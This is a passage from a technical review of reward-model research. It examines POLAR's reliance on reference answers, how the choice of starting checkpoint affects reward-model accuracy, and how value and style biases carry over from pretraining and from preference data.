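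POLAR always needs a reference to score a response, and the choice of reference strongly affects the score. In one of the paper's examples, the question is how many times the letter r occurs in "strawberry", and the reference is a short sentence with the right answer, 3. An exact copy of the reference scores 0.69. A response that spells out the word, counts correctly and also answers 3 scores −6.48, while the reference sentence with the answer changed to 2 scores −9.52. The ranking is right, but the difference in form between the two correct responses lowers the score by 7.2 points, more than twice the 3.0-point gap between the spelled-out response and the wrong one.

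Writing or generating a good reference for every prompt also costs money. The researchers report early signs that a reference from another prompt with similar reasoning can work too, which would reduce the cost, but they haven't tested this systematically.

They also trained five smaller models, from 50 million to 1 billion parameters, and found that the pretraining loss falls predictably with scale. On unseen data, it closely followed L = 0.9 × N^(−0.0425), where N is the number of parameters, so a model ten times as large has about 9% lower loss. Ten times the compute lowers it by about 8%. But this loss measures how well a model tells policies apart, and agreement with human preferences does not necessarily improve at the same rate. Between 1.8 and 7 billion parameters, the average preference accuracy rose only from 74.0% to 76.3%.

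### How much of the accuracy comes from the reference

The paper's abstract reports that the 7-billion-parameter POLAR model improved on the accuracy of the best existing reward models, from 54.8% to 81.0% on science and mathematics questions and from 57.9% to 85.5% on creative writing. In the main test, the RMB benchmark, POLAR received the top-ranked response as its reference and had to score the second-ranked response above the third, whereas an ordinary reward model makes the same choice without seeing the top-ranked one.

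To address this problem, the researchers also tested the existing models with the reference in the prompt, asking for a new response and scoring the candidates as answers to that request. This usually lowered accuracy. Skywork-Reward-27B, the strongest of the existing models in their detailed results, fell from 72.4% to 70.6% on average. But those models had never learned to use a reference, so the test is weak evidence of how useful a reference is. In the two categories from the abstract, adding the reference helped InternLM2-Reward-20B, which reached 60.7% on science and mathematics and 60.5% on creative writing. Against those scores, POLAR's gains are 20 and 25 points instead of 26 and 28. Over all categories, POLAR was 3.9 points ahead of Skywork.

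The paper's appendix has a fairer test. The team trained two more reward models on the same human rankings, starting directly from InternLM2.5. One used references the way POLAR does, and the other was an ordinary reward model. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training | 1.8 billion, average | 7 billion, average | 7 billion, science and mathematics | 7 billion, creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
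| Policy discrimination, then rankings with references | 74.0 | 76.3 | 81.0 | 85.5 |
| Rankings with references | 72.6 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 86.8 |
| Rankings without references | 63.3 | 70.8 | 54.8 | 65.8 |

Adding references raised the average by 9.3 points for the smaller model and 5.7 for the larger one. Adding the policy-discrimination stage raised it by a further 1.4 points for the smaller model and lowered it by 0.2 for the larger one. The large gains reported in the abstract therefore come almost entirely from the references. Judging from the percentages, there were only about 84 science and mathematics questions and 76 creative writing questions, so the differences between the first two rows in those columns could easily be due to chance.

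Even a method with no preference training did well in these categories when given the reference. It used an OpenAI embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers, and chose the candidate whose numbers were closer to the reference's. This reached 72.9% on science and mathematics and 78.1% on creative writing, well above both InternLM2-Reward-20B and Skywork-Reward-27B. Its overall average was only 65.5%, so similarity alone is not enough for every kind of question.

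The paper also says POLAR needs far fewer labels than its competitors, 150,000 against 15 million for *WorldPM* and 40 million for Skywork's 8-billion-parameter model. Nearly all of the 15 million are free forum votes. The Skywork figure conflicts with the paper's own description of that model as trained on 80,000 preference pairs. If that description is right, Skywork used about half as many labeled examples as POLAR.

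Only the comparison without pretraining is relevant to the choice of starting checkpoint, and in it the extra stage improved preference accuracy very little for the compute it used. Pretraining the larger POLAR model took 912 GPUs for 175 hours, or about 160,000 GPU-hours, not counting the compute used to generate the text. Training on the human rankings took about 8 GPU-hours. However, the researchers report a larger benefit from the pretraining when they used the reward models to train policies.

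## How much accuracy the starting checkpoint adds as human comparisons accumulate

POLAR's extra stage added almost nothing to accuracy once its reward models had trained on 150,000 human rankings, but it might have added a lot with only 1,500. A better starting checkpoint and a larger set of comparisons can partly replace each other, so a gain in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many comparisons the reward model trained on.

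### Measuring a start in comparisons saved

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) measured the benefit of pretraining as an amount of training data. They trained language models to predict Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on ordinary text. Then they calculated how much more Python a model starting from random weights would need to match a pretrained model of the same size. To match a pretrained model with 40 million parameters and 300,000 characters of Python, it would need about 1,000 times as much Python.

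The value of a starting checkpoint for a reward model can be measured the same way, as the number of additional comparisons a raw pretrained start would need to reach the same accuracy. The figures in this table are invented, based on the assumption that a raw start needs four times as many comparisons as an SFT start to reach the same accuracy, such as 4,000 instead of 1,000.

| Comparisons | Raw start | SFT start | Gain in points | Comparisons saved |
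|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60% | 65% | 5 | 3,000 |
| 4,000 | 65% | 68% | 3 | 12,000 |
| 16,000 | 68% | 70% | 2 | 48,000 |
| 64,000 | 70% | 71% | 1 | 192,000 |

As human comparisons accumulate, the gain in accuracy from the starting checkpoint shrinks from 5 points to 1, but the number of comparisons it saves grows from 3,000 to 192,000. The saving grows because accuracy levels off, so adding the last point through more comparisons takes a very large number of them. A developer who would never have collected those extra comparisons saves nothing and gains only the one point of accuracy.

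A constant factor is the simplest case. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) describes the loss as

L(p, f) = (G + A p^−α) f^−β + E

where p is the amount of pretraining data (plus one), f is the amount of fine-tuning data, and the other letters are constants. If a model without pretraining needs f₂ to match a pretrained model's loss at f₁, then f₂/f₁ = [(G + A) / (G + A p^−α)]^(1/β). This ratio doesn't depend on f₁, so pretraining multiplies any amount of data by the same factor.

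Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining saves proportionally less data as the amount of Python grows. In their fit, the data saved is proportional to D^0.18 × N^0.38, where D is the amount of Python and N is the number of parameters. Ten times as much Python increases the saving only 1.5 times, so the saving per character falls by a factor of 6.6. With enough data, pretraining even harmed their smallest models, which had about a million parameters. These ended up worse than models trained from scratch, and far more data than they needed did not close the gap. Hernandez and colleagues call this ossification, but they didn't try hard to remove it by tuning, and they think large models may behave differently.

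These results are all for next-token prediction on one programming language and, according to the paper, may not carry over to supervised learning. The measure is useful for reward models, but the exponents probably aren't.

### Forty starting models and one small dataset

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues kept the training data fixed and varied the starting model. They turned 40 chat models, with 0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters, into reward models using NVIDIA's HelpSteer2 data, which yields only about 7,000 comparisons. They tuned the learning rate separately for each model and tested the reward models on RewardBench. They treated Llama as the default choice because about half of the top 30 reward models on RewardBench at the time were built on Llama 3 models.

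In each of three size classes, some other model beat the Llama model by 3 to 14 percentage points. (The paper reports this range in percent, but its full results are in percentage points.) The best alternatives were Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 models. Some of the largest gains partly reflect size, since the Gemma model in the smallest class has 2.6 billion parameters and the Llama model has 1.2 billion. The 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 models are closer in size, and Qwen led by 3.1 points with one training method and 13.6 with the other.

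The gap was larger with the usual Bradley-Terry loss than with regression, which trains the model to predict annotators' ratings of a response on five qualities and uses a weighted sum of the predictions as the score. Regression did much better, especially with weaker starting checkpoints. Qwen2.5 7B scored 86.5% with regression and 76.1% with the Bradley-Terry loss. One Mistral 7B model scored 78.9% with regression and 54.5% with the Bradley-Terry loss, barely better than guessing.

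Ahrabian and colleagues found Bradley-Terry training unstable. One pass over 7,000 comparisons in batches of 64 gives only about 110 updates, and a single choice between two responses contains less information than ten ratings. The starting checkpoint should matter more when the model learns less from the labels, and these results suggest it does.

Training all these models took about 4,500 GPU-hours, so the team looked for a way to choose among them using less compute. Scores on many ordinary benchmarks correlated at 0.8 or more with reward-model accuracy, but the team couldn't reliably identify the top few models from any single benchmark. A formula combining parameter count with two coding tests, a safety test and an instruction-following test did better. But they fitted the final formula to all 40 models, so it might do worse on new ones.

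### Which stage of post-training helps

Differences between Qwen and Llama come largely from pretraining. To see what post-training adds, Ahrabian and colleagues also compared models trained from one pretrained model, Llama 3.1 8B. Tulu 3 is useful because its developers released a checkpoint after each post-training stage (SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards). The table gives percent accuracy on RewardBench using the regression method.

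| Starting checkpoint | Chat | Chat Hard | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained Llama | 93.9 | 53.7 | 64.7 | 79.1 | 72.9 |
| Tulu after SFT | 95.3 | 70.8 | 84.9 | 85.8 | 84.2 |
| Tulu after DPO | 94.7 | 69.1 | 82.3 | 80.1 | 81.6 |
| Tulu after reinforcement learning | 93.3 | 65.6 | 83.5 | 78.5 | 80.2 |
| Meta's Instruct model | 95.3 | 68.2 | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.2 |

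SFT added 11.3 points, mostly in Safety and in Chat Hard, which includes responses designed to look better than they are. Each later Tulu stage lost some of that gain. The researchers suggest that preference training slightly degrades other abilities. The fall in Reasoning surprised them because Tulu's last stage trains on mathematics. However, 69% of the Reasoning pairs test code.

Preference training can't always be harmful, because Meta's Instruct model also went through it and scored only a point below Tulu's SFT checkpoint. With 2,985 test pairs, the sampling error on a score near 84% is about 0.7 points. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, Meta's model scored highest, at 68.7%, and the three Tulu checkpoints scored 62.1%, 58.6% and 58.8% in order of training. The raw model has no Bradley-Terry result.

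Malik and colleagues ran a similar experiment with about 50 times as many comparisons. They combined 270,000 from the Tulu project, labeled by GPT-4o, with 80,000 that the Skywork team had selected from existing datasets. They trained with the Bradley-Terry loss. The table gives the RewardBench 2 score, in percent, of the best reward model they obtained from each starting checkpoint.

| Starting checkpoint | Factuality | Instructions | Math | Safety | Focus | Ties | Average |
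|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pretrained Llama 8B | 72.0 | 36.2 | 61.2 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 54.1 | 64.9 |
| Tulu 8B after SFT | 73.3 | 38.8 | 57.9 | 89.8 | 88.9 | 60.6 | 68.2 |
| Tulu 8B after DPO | 75.2 | 38.8 | 62.8 | 86.0 | 85.5 | 64.0 | 68.7 |
| Tulu 8B after reinforcement learning | 76.4 | 40.0 | 61.7 | 86.4 | 84.8 | 62.8 | 68.7 |
| Meta's Llama 8B Instruct | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 | 76.4 | 72.8 |
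| Raw pretrained Qwen 7B | 69.9 | 36.2 | 68.3 | 83.1 | 80.8 | 71.1 | 68.2 |
| Qwen 7B Instruct | 74.7 | 44.4 | 71.6 | 79.8 | 81.4 | 87.6 | 73.3 |

Both teams found that every post-trained checkpoint was a better starting point than the base model it came from. They disagree about the effect of further training after SFT. Here, the later Tulu checkpoints are slightly better than the SFT one, and Meta's Instruct model is clearly the best of the Llama group.

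The two benchmarks give different results for Tulu largely because they test different things. RewardBench 2's Safety and Focus questions are meant to improve on RewardBench's Safety and Chat Hard, and the later Tulu checkpoints score 3 to 4 points below the SFT one in both categories. Ahrabian and colleagues also found drops in these areas. On RewardBench 2, gains mainly in Factuality, Math and Ties offset the drops, but the original RewardBench has no category for Factuality or Ties. Later training seems to have made Tulu a better starting point for judging facts but a worse one for judging safety and relevance. Both benchmarks weight all categories equally, so their averages depend on which categories they include.

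The amount of data may also have contributed. When Malik and colleagues trained on only one of the two preference datasets, the SFT start beat the later checkpoints by 0.7 to 1.5 points, but when they trained on both, it trailed by 0.5 points. These gaps are small enough to be chance. The team also did most of its tuning on the SFT start, which favours it. However, Tulu's DPO stage had already used the Tulu comparisons, so most of the 350,000 pairs were not new to the later checkpoints.

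The advantage of Meta's Instruct model is harder to dismiss, although including Ties makes it look larger. Ties has only 102 prompts, such as a request to name a color of the rainbow, and a reward model does well if it scores all the right answers close together and above the wrong ones. Without Ties, the average gain over the raw start is 2.7 points for Tulu's SFT checkpoint, 5.1 for Meta's Instruct model and 2.7 for Qwen's. So Meta's post-training still added nearly twice as much as Tulu's SFT stage, starting from the same pretrained weights. It isn't clear which part of Meta's training made the difference.

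### What happens to the gain with more comparisons

Both studies compare starting from the raw Llama model with starting from Tulu's SFT checkpoint, the first using about 7,000 comparisons' worth of data and the second 350,000. The SFT checkpoint's advantage fell from 20.2 points to 7.1 on Safety, and from 17.1 points on Chat Hard in the first study to 5.7 on Focus in the second. However, reward models that started from the raw model made fewer errors in the second study, which left less room for improvement. Starting from the SFT checkpoint instead reduced errors on Safety by 57% in the first study and 41% in the second, and reduced them by 37% on Chat Hard and 34% on Focus. The tests and losses also differ between the studies, so these results only roughly indicate that the benefit shrinks with more data.

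Askell and colleagues varied the number of comparisons when they tested preference model pretraining, the intermediate stage of training on public votes and edits. With 500 comparisons from the final task, the extra stage clearly helped models above about a billion parameters on average across summary judgments, HellaSwag and five ethics datasets. With 5,000, it still helped the large models, but less. They tested the models on held-out examples from the same datasets used in the final training.

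Wang and colleagues tested a much wider range of dataset sizes with their vote-trained WorldPM models. They trained 7- and 72-billion-parameter reward models, with and without vote training, on HelpSteer2 (about 7,000 pairs), UltraFeedback (about 100,000) and a collection from the RLHFlow project (about 800,000). Each cell below gives percent accuracy without and then with vote training, corrected for length and formatting. OffsetBias tests whether a reward model prefers a correct answer to a well-written one that is wrong or off-topic.

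| Model and test | 7,000 pairs | 100,000 pairs | 800,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, OffsetBias | 78.9 → 86.6 | 81.7 → 82.9 | 83.4 → 85.7 |
| 7 billion, RewardBench reasoning | 88.0 → 96.4 | 92.4 → 95.4 | 95.9 → 96.8 |
| 7 billion, RM-Bench math | 70.7 → 76.0 | 72.1 → 75.7 | 76.6 → 80.4 |
| 72 billion, PPE coding | 70.5 → 78.8 | 75.0 → 79.5 | 82.3 → 82.4 |
| 72 billion, PPE math | 69.9 → 77.2 | 72.8 → 78.2 | 79.4 → 83.0 |
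| 72 billion, RM-Bench math | 72.8 → 77.7 | 73.7 → 77.8 | 87.8 → 86.2 |

As human comparisons accumulate, the larger model's gain on coding falls from 8.3 points to 0.1. On RM-Bench math, the smaller model's gain falls only from 5.3 points to 3.9, while the larger model goes from a gain of 4.9 points to a loss of 1.6.

Vote training raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average accuracy across all 18 reward-model tests by 2.6, 1.2 and 1.3 points, in order from the smallest comparison dataset to the largest. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 3.3, 1.4 and 0.3 points, which is more than the smaller model on the first two datasets but less on the largest. With 800,000 pairs, vote training lowered the larger model's accuracy on seven of the 18 tests.

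Those losses could be ossification, but the largest has a simpler explanation. Without vote training, the larger model's accuracy on RM-Bench math rose by 14 points between the second dataset and the third, so the model evidently learned from the RLHFlow pairs most of what it would have learned from the votes. A difference of 1.6 points between two runs is also not strong evidence of harm. On the other mathematics test, vote training still improved accuracy by 3.7 points.

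The datasets in the columns also differ in more than size. For example, UltraFeedback uses AI feedback, while human annotators labeled HelpSteer2. Without vote training, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 81.3% on Chat Hard after the 7,000 HelpSteer2 pairs and 77.5% after 100,000 from UltraFeedback. A clean test of the effect of size would draw samples of different sizes from one dataset.

The correction for style hides part of the benefit of vote training. For each test, Wang and colleagues fitted weights for length and formatting that made the reward model's scores agree as well as possible with the labels, which helps a model that relies too much on length. Without the correction, vote training improved the smaller model's OffsetBias accuracy by 18.6 points with 7,000 pairs and by 7.0 points with 800,000. A large part of the advantage was therefore that the vote-trained model was less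 easily misled by style, and the model from the ordinary starting checkpoint was still more easily misled after 800,000 pairs.

Some of these gains look enormous when measured in comparisons saved. On OffsetBias, the smaller vote-trained model did better with 7,000 pairs than the ordinary one with 800,000, which would be a saving of more than 790,000 comparisons. On RM-Bench math, its accuracy with 7,000 pairs lies between the ordinary model's results with 100,000 and 800,000. These estimates are very rough because the datasets differ, and they don't account for the training on 15 million votes.

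Malik and colleagues' results allow a better estimate because their smaller datasets are subsets of the larger one. A reward model started from Tulu's SFT checkpoint scored 66.7% after training on only the 80,000 Skywork pairs, while one started from the raw Llama model scored 64.9% after training on all 350,000 pairs. By that measure, starting from the SFT checkpoint saved at least 270,000 comparisons. But with only the 270,000 Tulu pairs, the model started from the same SFT checkpoint scored 63.5%, so the better start did not make up for the missing 80,000.

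Starting from Qwen's Instruct model did not make up for leaving out either dataset. It scored 64.5% when trained on only the Skywork pairs and 63.7% when trained on only the Tulu pairs, compared with 68.2% for the raw Qwen model trained on both. A starting checkpoint can replace some kinds of comparisons much better than others, and how many it can replace also depends on the pretrained model.

### Why InstructGPT's starting checkpoints gave similar results

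Ouyang and colleagues got similar results from all three of their starting checkpoints, and there are three plausible reasons why later teams did not.

The InstructGPT team had hundreds of thousands of comparisons, so the raw start may have caught up. In the invented example, a start that quadruples the value of every comparison would add about a point or less at that scale, a gap small enough to call the results "similar". The WorldPM results for the 72-billion-parameter model fit this explanation well. But the number of comparisons can't be the whole explanation, because Malik and colleagues also had hundreds of thousands of pairs, and their post-trained starts still led by 3.3 to 7.9 points.

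The kind of test may matter more. Ouyang and colleagues probably compared starting checkpoints on held-out comparisons from their own labelers. The choice of checkpoint can stop mattering on such data but still matter on other tests. Yang and colleagues found this pattern with their text-prediction loss, whose benefit mostly disappeared on pairs from the training collection but hardly changed on HHH-Alignment. Ahrabian and colleagues, Malik and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues all measured their gains on outside benchmarks. Their results fit this explanation, but their main comparisons don't include accuracy on held-out pairs from the training data, so we can't tell whether the gap closes there.

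The third possibility is that InstructGPT's SFT, which used only about 13,000 prompts, taught the model much less than recent post-training does. Meta's post-training and Tulu's SFT improved the same Llama model by very different amounts, so an early and fairly small SFT stage might have added almost nothing for a reward model to use.

The later studies changed both the SFT and the test, so they can't show which was responsible. Researchers could find out by training reward models from raw Llama and from Tulu's SFT checkpoint on samples of 5,000, 50,000 and 350,000 pairs from one dataset, then testing them on held-out pairs from that dataset and on an outside benchmark. If the accuracy gap between the two sets of models closed only on the held-out pairs, the choice of test would probably explain InstructGPT's result. If the gap stayed open on both tests, weaker SFT would be the more likely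 reason.

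## Which values and stylistic preferences a reward model inherits

Two reward models can be equally accurate on a benchmark and still prefer different kinds of answers. The starting checkpoint already has tendencies, such as naming love rather than freedom as the greatest thing in the world, and the comparisons used to train the reward model may contain little to change them. There is good evidence that reward models inherit some preferences between values from pretraining. Stylistic preferences seem to depend more on the comparisons.

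### Scoring every one-word answer

Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, introduced a way to find such preferences without choosing the candidate answers in advance. They had a reward model score every token in its vocabulary as a response to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" This produces a complete ranking of single-token answers, about 128,000 for Llama 3 and about 256,000 for Gemma.

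They did this for ten reward models from the RewardBench leaderboard, four built on Gemma 2 and six on Llama 3 models. Three of the ten came from Yang and colleagues, who trained the two smallest, with 2 and 3 billion parameters, on the same preference data. The Gemma-based model of these two gave its highest scores to variants of "love", along with words such as "wonder" and "hope". The Llama-based model scored "freedom" highest, at 3.36, compared with 3.25 for "LOVE" and 2.28 for "love". It also gave high scores to "opportunity" and "discovery".

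The lowest scores differed too. The Gemma-based model gave them mostly to slurs and words for violence, and the Llama-based one mostly to fragments of computer code. But both put some words for minority groups near the bottom, even though the question was about the greatest thing ever. The researchers suspect this comes from the preference data, where such words may appear mainly in rejected responses, which would mean that not every troubling preference comes from the starting checkpoint.

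Across all ten models, the base model explained about 27% of the variation in how similar two models' rankings were. Controlling for each model's position on RewardBench removed most of this effect, but ten models are too few to separate the influence of the base model from that of RewardBench position. The three highest-ranked models were all Gemma models with 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama models had more than 8 billion.

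The reward models also tended to score common English words higher than rare ones. This is partly because positive words are more common, but the effect remained in some models after Christian and colleagues corrected for that. For the question about the worst thing ever, it remained in eight of the ten models. They suggest that some of the pretrained model's word probabilities carry over into the reward.

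### Agency and communion

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) measures the difference between Llama and Gemma by combining the token scores with dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse texts. One dictionary covers agency words, which concern a person's own goals (such as "success", "skills" and "freedom"), and communion words, which concern relationships (such as "love", "friends" and "family"). It lists many words as stems, which the team completed by hand because a computer search for words beginning with "win" would also count "winter".

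Half of the 54 versions of the question were about the best thing and half were about the worst. The worst-thing versions are an important control because a reward model that simply favours the word "love" would score it highly as an answer to either question. A reward model that favours love as a value should rank "love" high among the best things and low among the worst.

The same ten reward models passed this test. For the positive questions, Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. For the negative questions, both differences reversed. The effect sizes (Cohen's d) were between 0.40 and 0.43, so the averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The two groups therefore overlap a good deal. If the rankings followed bell curves, a random one from the group that favours a category would be higher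 than a random one from the other group about 61% of the time.

The ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words than agency words, on average, for both Gemma-based and Llama-based models, but the margin was smaller for the Llama-based models. Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

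A second dictionary, based on a theory of moral intuitions, gave less consistent results. For positive questions, Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed for negative questions. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher for both kinds of question, so these differences may reflect a preference for certain words rather than for the values they express.

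### Tracing the difference to pretraining

The ten reward models differ in size, data and training method as well as in base model, so the team also looked at the language models. They took 82 nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and compared the probabilities that Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B gave each one as an answer. Both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained versions showed the same pattern as the reward models, including the reversal for negative questions.

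If the difference was already there after pretraining, starting from the raw Llama model instead of its assistant version won't avoid it, and only a different pretrained model might.

The team then compared the two language models across the whole vocabulary by treating the difference between them as a reward. The idea comes from the formula behind POLAR, in which a reward function is, up to a constant, the log-ratio between a target policy and an initial one. Any two language models can take these roles. If p(y) is the probability that Gemma gives to a token y and q(y) is the probability that Llama gives it, the reward that would turn Gemma into Llama is

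r(y) = β log [ q(y) / p(y) ] + constant

This is called an implicit reward, because no one trained a reward model to produce it. In a token search, it can rank tokens that both models would almost never write above plausible answers. Suppose Gemma answers "Freedom" 10% of the time and Llama 50% of the time. The log-ratio is log 5, or 1.6. A meaningless token with a probability of one in a trillion under Gemma and one in a hundred million under Llama has a log-ratio of log 10,000, or 9.2, so it ranks far above "Freedom".

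Christian and colleagues therefore multiply the log-ratio by the token's average probability under the two models:

score(y) = ½ [p(y) + q(y)] × log [ q(y) / p(y) ]

"Freedom" now gets 0.3 × 1.6, or about 0.48, while the meaningless token gets about 0.00000005. To check that the score detects a change in values, they fine-tuned a copy of Gemma to answer with ten words related to authority, such as "obedience" and "duty". When they compared the copy with the original, those ten words had the ten highest scores.

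In the comparison between the small Gemma and Llama models, "Freedom" scored highest among about 85,500 shared tokens. "Love" scored second lowest, above only a formatting mark for bold text. The team repeated the comparison for 21 pairs of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 models (2 to 27 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion). "Freedom" scored above "Love" in every pair, and the gap generally widened with model size.

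The widening doesn't necessarily mean that larger models have these preferences more strongly, because the score also grows when a model concentrates its probability on one answer, which larger models may do more. The score is better understood as a measure of which words account for most of the visible difference between the two models. Because it is weighted by probability, it is no longer the reward in the formula, and training Gemma to maximize it would not produce Llama.

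In *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin and colleagues (2026) report that implicit reward models generalize worse than those with a reward head and rely more on superficial features of individual tokens. This is another reason for caution, because a log-ratio that favours the word "Freedom" may not favour a paragraph that defends freedom in other words.

### How long the difference lasts

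To find out how many human comparisons it takes to remove this difference, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B. They used the same data and settings for both models, with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss and two passes through the data. The datasets were Skywork's collection of about 77,000 comparisons and samples of 13,000 to 106,000 comparisons from Unified-Feedback. The team saved each model every 1,000 updates and scored the vocabulary again each time.

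In the Skywork run, the gap between the two models was widest at the first saved checkpoint. It narrowed over the next few checkpoints and leveled off about a third of the way through training, without closing. By then the models had been trained on about 50,000 comparisons, less than one full pass through the data.

The two models had moved towards each other. The Gemma-based one raised its scores for agency words such as "choice" and lowered them for communion words such as "neighbors" and "volunteers". The Llama-based one raised its scores for "families" and "marriages" and lowered them for "accuracy" and "decision". This suggests that the preferences in the data lie between the two starting points, and neither model began with the labelers' values.

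Among the finished models, the gap shrank as the number of comparisons grew, and it had largely closed by roughly 100,000 comparisons. The choice of dataset made little difference. Many reward models train on fewer comparisons. The HelpSteer2 dataset, for example, has about 7,000.

The number of comparisons needed probably depends on what they are about. Most preference data consists of ordinary requests, and few pairs force a choice between independence and friendship, so the loss has little direct effect on how the model ranks the two. Similarly, the loss doesn't determine how the model ranks accuracy and confidence when they always occur together. A much smaller set of comparisons chosen to test these values might work as well as 100,000 general ones, although the team didn't try this.

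A reward model started from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, from a third model family, favoured communion words even more than the Gemma-based one. Its preference did not shrink during the Skywork run and may have grown. Even with 106,000 comparisons, the gap between Qwen and each of the other two remained. Since Gemma's preference did fade, the same comparisons can apparently affect two starting checkpoints differently, rather than simply wearing away the preferences of each.

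The training method may also have preserved some of the difference. The team used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. This limits how much training can change the network. Training all the weights might close the gap with fewer comparisons.

### The models trained on more than 630,000 comparisons

A large gap also remained between the Gemma- and Llama-based reward models from Yang and colleagues, which had trained on more than 630,000 comparisons. Yang and colleagues trained these models with their text-prediction loss, which is meant to protect the starting model's features and could preserve the probabilities that make "Love" or "Freedom" a likely answer. Because this loss may explain some of the gap, the result is only tentative evidence that even a very large dataset can fail to remove the difference.

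Christian and colleagues raise this possibility and say that more targeted experiments are needed. Testing it would require training Gemma- and Llama-based reward models on the same 630,000 comparisons, with and without the text-prediction loss. If the gap closed only without that loss, the loss would be responsible. Until someone runs this experiment, the result is weak evidence about ordinary reward models.

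If the text-prediction loss is the cause, developers face a trade-off, because the loss makes reward models more accurate on unfamiliar responses but would also preserve unwanted preferences.

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" that prompted this research came from two models trained with a text-prediction loss, so it may exaggerate what happens in ordinary training. The gap in the team's own runs is better evidence because those models were trained without that loss.

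### What one-word answers leave out

People rarely ask an assistant to name the greatest thing ever in one word. A reward model could prefer "Freedom" as a one-word answer and still give sensible scores to two long replies about whether to move away from one's parents. In 2025, Christian and colleagues also searched for high-scoring responses of several tokens and found similar patterns, but the responses were still very short and came from an optimization procedure.

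The method can also pick out odd tokens. By the end of the Skywork run, the five highest-scoring tokens for the Qwen-based model included "Create", "Learning" and most of the word "MERCHANTABILITY", a term familiar from software licences. None of these is obviously related to friendship or family. The finding that Qwen favours communion comes from the ranks of all the dictionary words, many of which are far from the top.

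The controlled runs covered only models with 2 to 3 billion parameters and tracked only agency and communion. Larger models might need a different number of comparisons, and other values might be easier or harder to change. All the runs also started from instruction-tuned models, so they don't show whether starting from a base model would leave a larger gap.

Christian and colleagues cite work by Murthy and colleagues (2026), who tracked how language models trade off values during RLHF. The choice of base model also had a lasting effect there, and the gaps were largest at the start and narrowed without closing. Because that study examined the models that write responses, it offers some support for the general pattern but does not replicate the result for reward models.

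Starting from a checkpoint trained on fifteen million public forum votes could replace much of what a reward model inherits from pretraining with the preferences of forum users. That is 150 times as many judgments as it took to largely close the gap between Llama and Gemma. However, Wang and colleagues trained only Qwen models on their forum data and did not test for agency or communion.

### Style depends more on the comparisons

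*One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, three of which let us compare how the starting checkpoint and later training affect style. Skywork trained two of the three in the same way, one from Llama 3.1 8B and the other from Qwen3 8B. The third, from Malik and colleagues, also started from a Llama 3.1 8B model but was trained differently. If stylistic preferences came mainly from the starting checkpoint, the two Llama-based models should resemble each other most.

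One test measures whether a reward model favours the style of a particular language model. For each of 4,800 responses, the researchers calculated how probable the response was under that model, adjusted for length, and subtracted the median for nine other models. A high result means the response is more typical of that model than of the others. They then calculated the correlation between this result and the reward.

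The table shows some of these correlations and three other measurements. The first is the correlation between a response's length and its score on RewardBench 2. The second is how often the reward model preferred a wrong answer that the user had suggested, on questions where it otherwise picked the right one. The third is the drop in accuracy when the correct answer began with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think".

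| Test | Skywork, from Llama | Skywork, from Qwen | Malik and colleagues, from Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style of Qwen2.5 7B | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
| Style of Llama 3.1 8B | 0.19 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Style of Qwen3 8B | 0.08 | 0.06 | 0.06 |
| Style of Gemma 2 9B | 0.05 | −0.01 | −0.12 |
| Style of Llama 2 7B | −0.21 | −0.12 | 0.01 |
| Longer responses | 0.27 | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Agreement with a wrong user | 31% | 24% | 58% |
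| Drop for an uncertain answer | 27.1 points | 23.1 points | 22.6 points |

On most of these tests, the two Skywork models are closer to each other than the two Llama-based models are. In the style test, the correlations of the two Skywork models differ by an average of 0.05 across all ten language models, compared with 0.09 for the two Llama-based models. The two pairs differ most on agreement with a wrong user, where the Llama-based models are 27 points apart and the Skywork models 7. Three reward models are too few to be conclusive, but these results suggest that the training data is the more important influence.

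The Skywork model built on Qwen3 8B did not favour Qwen3 8B's style more than the Llama-based one did. This seems to conflict with Malik and colleagues' finding that reward models favour text from their own base model. But they described that preference as slight, and they also found that training data had an effect, since reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project ranked Tulu's responses higher than those trained on Skywork's data did.

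All these style correlations are modest. A correlation of 0.25 accounts for about 6% of the variation in how a reward model ranks responses.

Some of these preferences are easy to reduce after training. Fein and colleagues averaged the hidden states for long correct answers and for short ones, and took the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. If p is that direction, scaled to length 1, and h is the hidden state of a new response, they replace h with

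h − (p · h) p

before the reward head computes the score. The head can then no longer use that direction. In an older reward model that strongly favoured long responses, this cut the correlation between length and score from 0.61 to 0.07. Similar corrections reduced the penalty for uncertain answers, and average accuracy on RewardBench 2 fell by less than a point.

The correction did not work for agreement with users, because removing that direction also made the reward models less likely to agree when the user was right. Preferences for a particular model's style also seem too complex to correct this way. The researchers did not test the correction on values such as agency and communion. It might work if one direction in the hidden states represents them, but it could also remove information that a reward model needs to judge answers about families or careers.

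### Reliance on length

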